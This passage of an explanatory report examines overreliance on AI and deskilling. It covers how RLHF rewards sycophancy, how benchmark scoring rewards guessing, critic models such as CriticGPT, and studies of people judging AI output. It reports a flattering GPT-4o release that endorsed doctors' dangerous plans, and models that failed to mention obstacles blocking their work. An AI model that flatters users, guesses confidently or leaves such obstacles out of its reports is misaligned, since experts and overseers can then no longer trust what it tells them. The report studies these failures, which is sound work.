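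The participants were members of the public, the AI was always right, and the whole test took about six minutes. It also measured whether people learned new facts, not whether they kept existing skills. To find out whether answering before seeing the AI's answer prevents deskilling, researchers would have to assign some experts to answer first and others to see the AI's answer first, then test both groups without AI months later.

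The effect may also depend on the skill. A doctor who always makes her own diagnosis first keeps practising diagnosis, but if an AI then reminds her of every missing test, she gets less practice at checking her own work. The programmers who repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code had the lowest quiz scores. There were only four of them, but their results suggest that an AI checker could weaken an expert's ability to find her own mistakes.

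### Skills that experts can afford to lose

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors' skills were being reallocated. If AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding how to treat each growth. They compare this to the effects of calculators and autopilot.

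The Polish study did not measure whether doctors got better at anything else, so it cannot show that they reallocated their skills. The comparisons with calculators and autopilot also support different conclusions. People can safely forget long division because calculators are almost always right and always available, but pilots sometimes have to take over from autopilot. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots use autopilot less, out of concern about overreliance.

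Van de Sande and colleagues accept that losing a skill is unsafe if people will need it when the AI is unavailable, working badly or misleading them. A hospital could postpone colonoscopies if the AI broke down, but it is harder to guard against growths that the AI fails to mark. In another letter about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors who wait for the AI's marks may miss these growths.

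Both letters recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, so if they did lose skill, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Switching the AI off can also be worse for patients, since the less experienced Norwegian doctors found fewer growths without it. Practicing on simulated cases would avoid that problem.

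Trainees are a harder case, because they can't fall back on a skill they never had. A profession could let most of its members give up a skill as long as enough of them still learned it to check the AI and teach others. It would then have to know who had learned it. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the programming-contest site Codeforces, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI although only one has learned from it. Its results suggest that contests that ban AI help to tell them apart.

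For the same reason, van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show whether they are learning, while experiments that measure learning are small. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. If doctors are like the Turkish students, hospitals can't rely on them to notice a decline themselves. The students who had used the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less.

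## Whether models can be trained to support human judgment

People are often poor judges of which help is good for them, as the students who overestimated their learning showed. Developers train language models partly on what people like, so if people like being agreed with, training can produce a model that flatters them. A better interface will not fix this, since it can only display the objections that the model produces.

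### How approval rewards agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a language model's answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores each answer. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's mistaken belief. Let p be the share of answers that agree with the mistake before training, and β the strength of the push towards high scores. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores r₁ and every correction scores r₀. Then:

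share that agree after training = p·e^(βr₁) ÷ [p·e^(βr₁) + (1 − p)·e^(βr₀)]

Training makes a model give higher-scoring answers more often, whether they agree with an expert or correct her. Suppose a doctor tells the model that her patient has a viral infection when he actually has endocarditis, and the model agrees with her 30% of the time before training. If agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections, training raises that share to 54% when β, the weight given to the scores, is 1, and to 76% when β is 2. If corrections score one point higher, the share falls to 14% when β is 1.

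Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake or answers that correct it. They took factual questions and had the user suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. The researchers had instructed the model to agree or disagree, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary chatbot flatters people.

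Raters may reward agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, but they did not test this.

ChatGPT users can rate answers to their own questions with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the model within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on these ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

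An agreeable model is a poor critic because it tends not to object when the expert is wrong. GPT-4o, for example, repeated doctors' dangerous plans without objecting.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of one point would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep the share at 30%. This would stop training from making the model more sycophantic, but would not remove its existing sycophancy. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect when an answer agrees with one, which is hard when a user only hints at the belief. Penalising all agreement would produce a model that objects to sound decisions.

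### How scoring rewards guessing

Models also learn to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares them to students facing a hard exam. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer cost a point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues want the designers of the most influential tests to change their scoring, because developers will otherwise keep optimising for tests that reward guesses.

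According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. A model that sounded unsure when it was likely to be wrong would help an expert more, because she would know which answers to check.

### What to change in the model, the interface and the user

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of overreliance into three groups, each with its own remedies.

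| | What encourages overreliance | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Flattery, a confident tone, human-like language | Rewards that discourage unwarranted certainty, wording that conveys doubt |
| Interface | No sign of uncertainty, nothing to slow the user down | Statements of the model's limits, an extra step before accepting an answer |
| User | Little time or attention, false ideas about what AI can do | Teaching people how AI fails |

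The remedies depend on each other. An interface can warn the doctor about doubtful answers only if the model can identify them. A pause before she accepts a diagnosis gives her time to think, but doesn't supply the objection that a flattering model left out. Ibrahim and colleagues also expect education to achieve little if the system encourages people to rely on it.

Some researchers acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of harm from overreliance on language models, and they attribute this partly to a lack of good ways to measure overreliance. For example, counting how often people accept an AI's answers can miss its influence in a long conversation, where a person may reject the AI's conclusion but keep its framing of the problem.

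### Training a model to criticise

Developers can also train a model specifically to find faults. In 2022, OpenAI reported in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* that people noticed flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticisms. Two years later, it trained CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT.

Raters often can't tell whether a criticism is right or whether it missed something worse. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) therefore paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They asked for bugs that an existing AI critic had missed in at least one of three attempts.

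The programmer who had planted the bug then compared four criticisms of the code, three from models and one written by the programmer. The programmer rated each from one to seven on whether it caught the planted bug, covered every serious problem, avoided invented or petty complaints, and was helpful overall. The team trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT to score well on it. This is still training on approval, but the raters knew of at least one real fault, so confident wording was less likely to win them over. Critics trained without the planted bugs were much worse.

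A critic that makes more complaints catches more bugs, but also raises more false alarms. To control this, the team had CriticGPT write 28 candidate criticisms and pick the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

A higher k favours longer criticisms, which find more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would help reviewers most.

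CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The team estimated that a model without CriticGPT's special training would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match it.

In another test, reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments filled in. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those of people working alone, with fewer false or petty complaints than CriticGPT's but more than those of people alone. The reviewers mainly contributed by filtering the AI's complaints, which is different from using the AI to refine their own judgment.

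OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it found a problem, people who saw its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without criticism, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and some people may have believed a false complaint. The researchers did not test whether ChatGPT would improve if its raters used CriticGPT. They warn that a critic might remove some human biases and introduce others.

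### Critics since CriticGPT

OpenAI's later code reviewer can read a whole project and run the code, while CriticGPT saw only short pieces. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, deliberately let it miss some bugs to avoid false alarms, because programmers bypass tools that waste their time. In their view, a comment is worth showing only if this is positive:

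P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 70% chance of being right saves an average of 42 − 10 − 6 = 26 minutes. One with a 30% chance loses an average of 6 minutes (18 − 10 − 14 = −6), so the reviewer should leave it out.

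The best critic for training a model is different from the best critic for assisting a person. A critic used in training can raise many false alarms because no person has to read them, so Trębacz and colleagues treat training and assistance as separate tasks. In any profession that wants an AI checker, a critic that works well inside a developer's training process could exhaust the experts who use it.

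At OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. A change doesn't prove that the comment was right, and the figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so it may overlook the kinds of mistake it makes itself. So far they have found its reviews similarly effective on AI-written code, where 46% of comments led to changes, and on code written by people, where 53% did.

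Other researchers judge a critic by whether its advice leads to better answers. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) trains critics to produce better revisions. *Critique-RL* (2025) first trains a critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, then rewards advice that helps another model fix its answer. In a check of 600 criticisms that had led to a correct fix, 93.3% were of high quality. That sample contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often the critic invents faults. Advice that works on a model that revises its answer on request may also fail with a doctor who is too proud or too busy to reconsider.

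### Judging work that people could not produce

All of this training depends on people who can recognise a good answer, which gets harder as models become more capable than they are. Researchers are therefore testing whether AI can help people judge AI. A rater checking an answer she could not have written is in much the same position as a doctor reviewing advice from a program that has more medical knowledge than she does.

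In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. An AI checker that searched the web was right about 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of human raters was right about 80.6%. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences and the AI the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

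The team then tried nine kinds of help, mainly to see how people did on these 280 sentences. Three conditions show the pattern.

| What each rater saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Evidence alone was the only help that made raters more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score caused overreliance. When raters saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, they did about as well as with no help, perhaps because they ignored both. These results support Miller's proposal to give experts evidence without a recommendation, at least where the evidence is a few sentences quoted from a website.

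When human raters were given evidence, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the baseline was raters' unassisted work from the first round. In a later round, individual raters without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. By then, evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. Assistance that suits beginners can evidently hold back people who have become good at the task.

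A wrong answer that people have already seen may mislead them even if they research the question carefully. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to a language model, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall.

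In a second study, 106 freelancers saw an AI's answer to each of 48 questions and researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received the AI's suggestions on what to look up. This half answered 73% of the questions correctly, the others 74%, and the AI 75%. Someone who accepted every AI answer without doing any research would have done slightly better and saved about 16 hours. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

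People who caught the model's mistakes in the first study often noticed that it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail with a model whose mistakes were consistent. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results and concluded that people had probably done well because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

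Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing between human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. On questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. They did not get significantly better at catching its mistakes.

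*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or a model was lying. Majority votes of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. But both kinds of AI help tested in the study made people repeat more of the AI's mistakes.

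| Kind of help | All items: without → with help | Items the AI got wrong: without → with help |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers with reasons | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Task split into parts, many already answered | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

The study did not randomise who received help, so other differences may explain part of the change. But with the second method, people became slightly more accurate overall while catching far fewer of the AI's errors. If a developer trained the next model on their judgments, more of those errors would count as good answers.

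### What current models do

Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting they don't know. The figure for OpenAI's model comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the other three from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

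| Model | Share of questions it could not answer correctly on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A highly capable model therefore doesn't have to guess often. But a model with a lower guessing rate doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes, because the rate covers only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest. The first gives about six wrong answers and the second about seven. The expert could still more easily tell what the second model doesn't know.

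Models can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its November 2026 announcement, OpenAI reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A lawyer who receives a summary that looks complete would have no reason to suspect that the AI never opened one of the contracts. OpenAI also reported that extra instructions in Codex, its coding tool, substantially reduce these omissions, so developers can correct some of this behaviour without retraining the model.

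### What developers say about independent thinking

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their models should treat users' judgment. In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, offer balanced perspectives, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help.

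The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to help users make their own best decisions, which includes raising important considerations without steering users towards an agenda. They also tell models not to flatter users or change position just to agree with them, and they treat a confident wrong answer as worse than no answer.

Under either document, an AI should tell the doctor about the missing blood cultures even if she seems sure of her diagnosis. Anthropic is more explicit that reliance itself can be a problem. Its test is whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection, which allows for different answers for a trainee and a busy specialist. But a model often can't identify which of them is asking. Neither company requires its models to withhold an answer until the user has thought about the question.

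Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The company concluded that it also needed to test whether models meet its stated goals, and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

### When a computer can check the answer

In some fields, people can rely on an AI's result without trusting the model or following its reasoning. A mathematician can have the AI write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Flattery and confident wording have no effect on this check. People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they think it means.

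The same option exists for software when someone can state exactly what a program must do and have a computer check a proof that it does. Ordinary tests are weaker because they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

Most expert judgments can't be checked this way. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a court file, as the Californian assistant does, but not that the quotation justifies a ruling. No program can prove from a patient's notes that he has endocarditis, because the notes may be incomplete or wrong.
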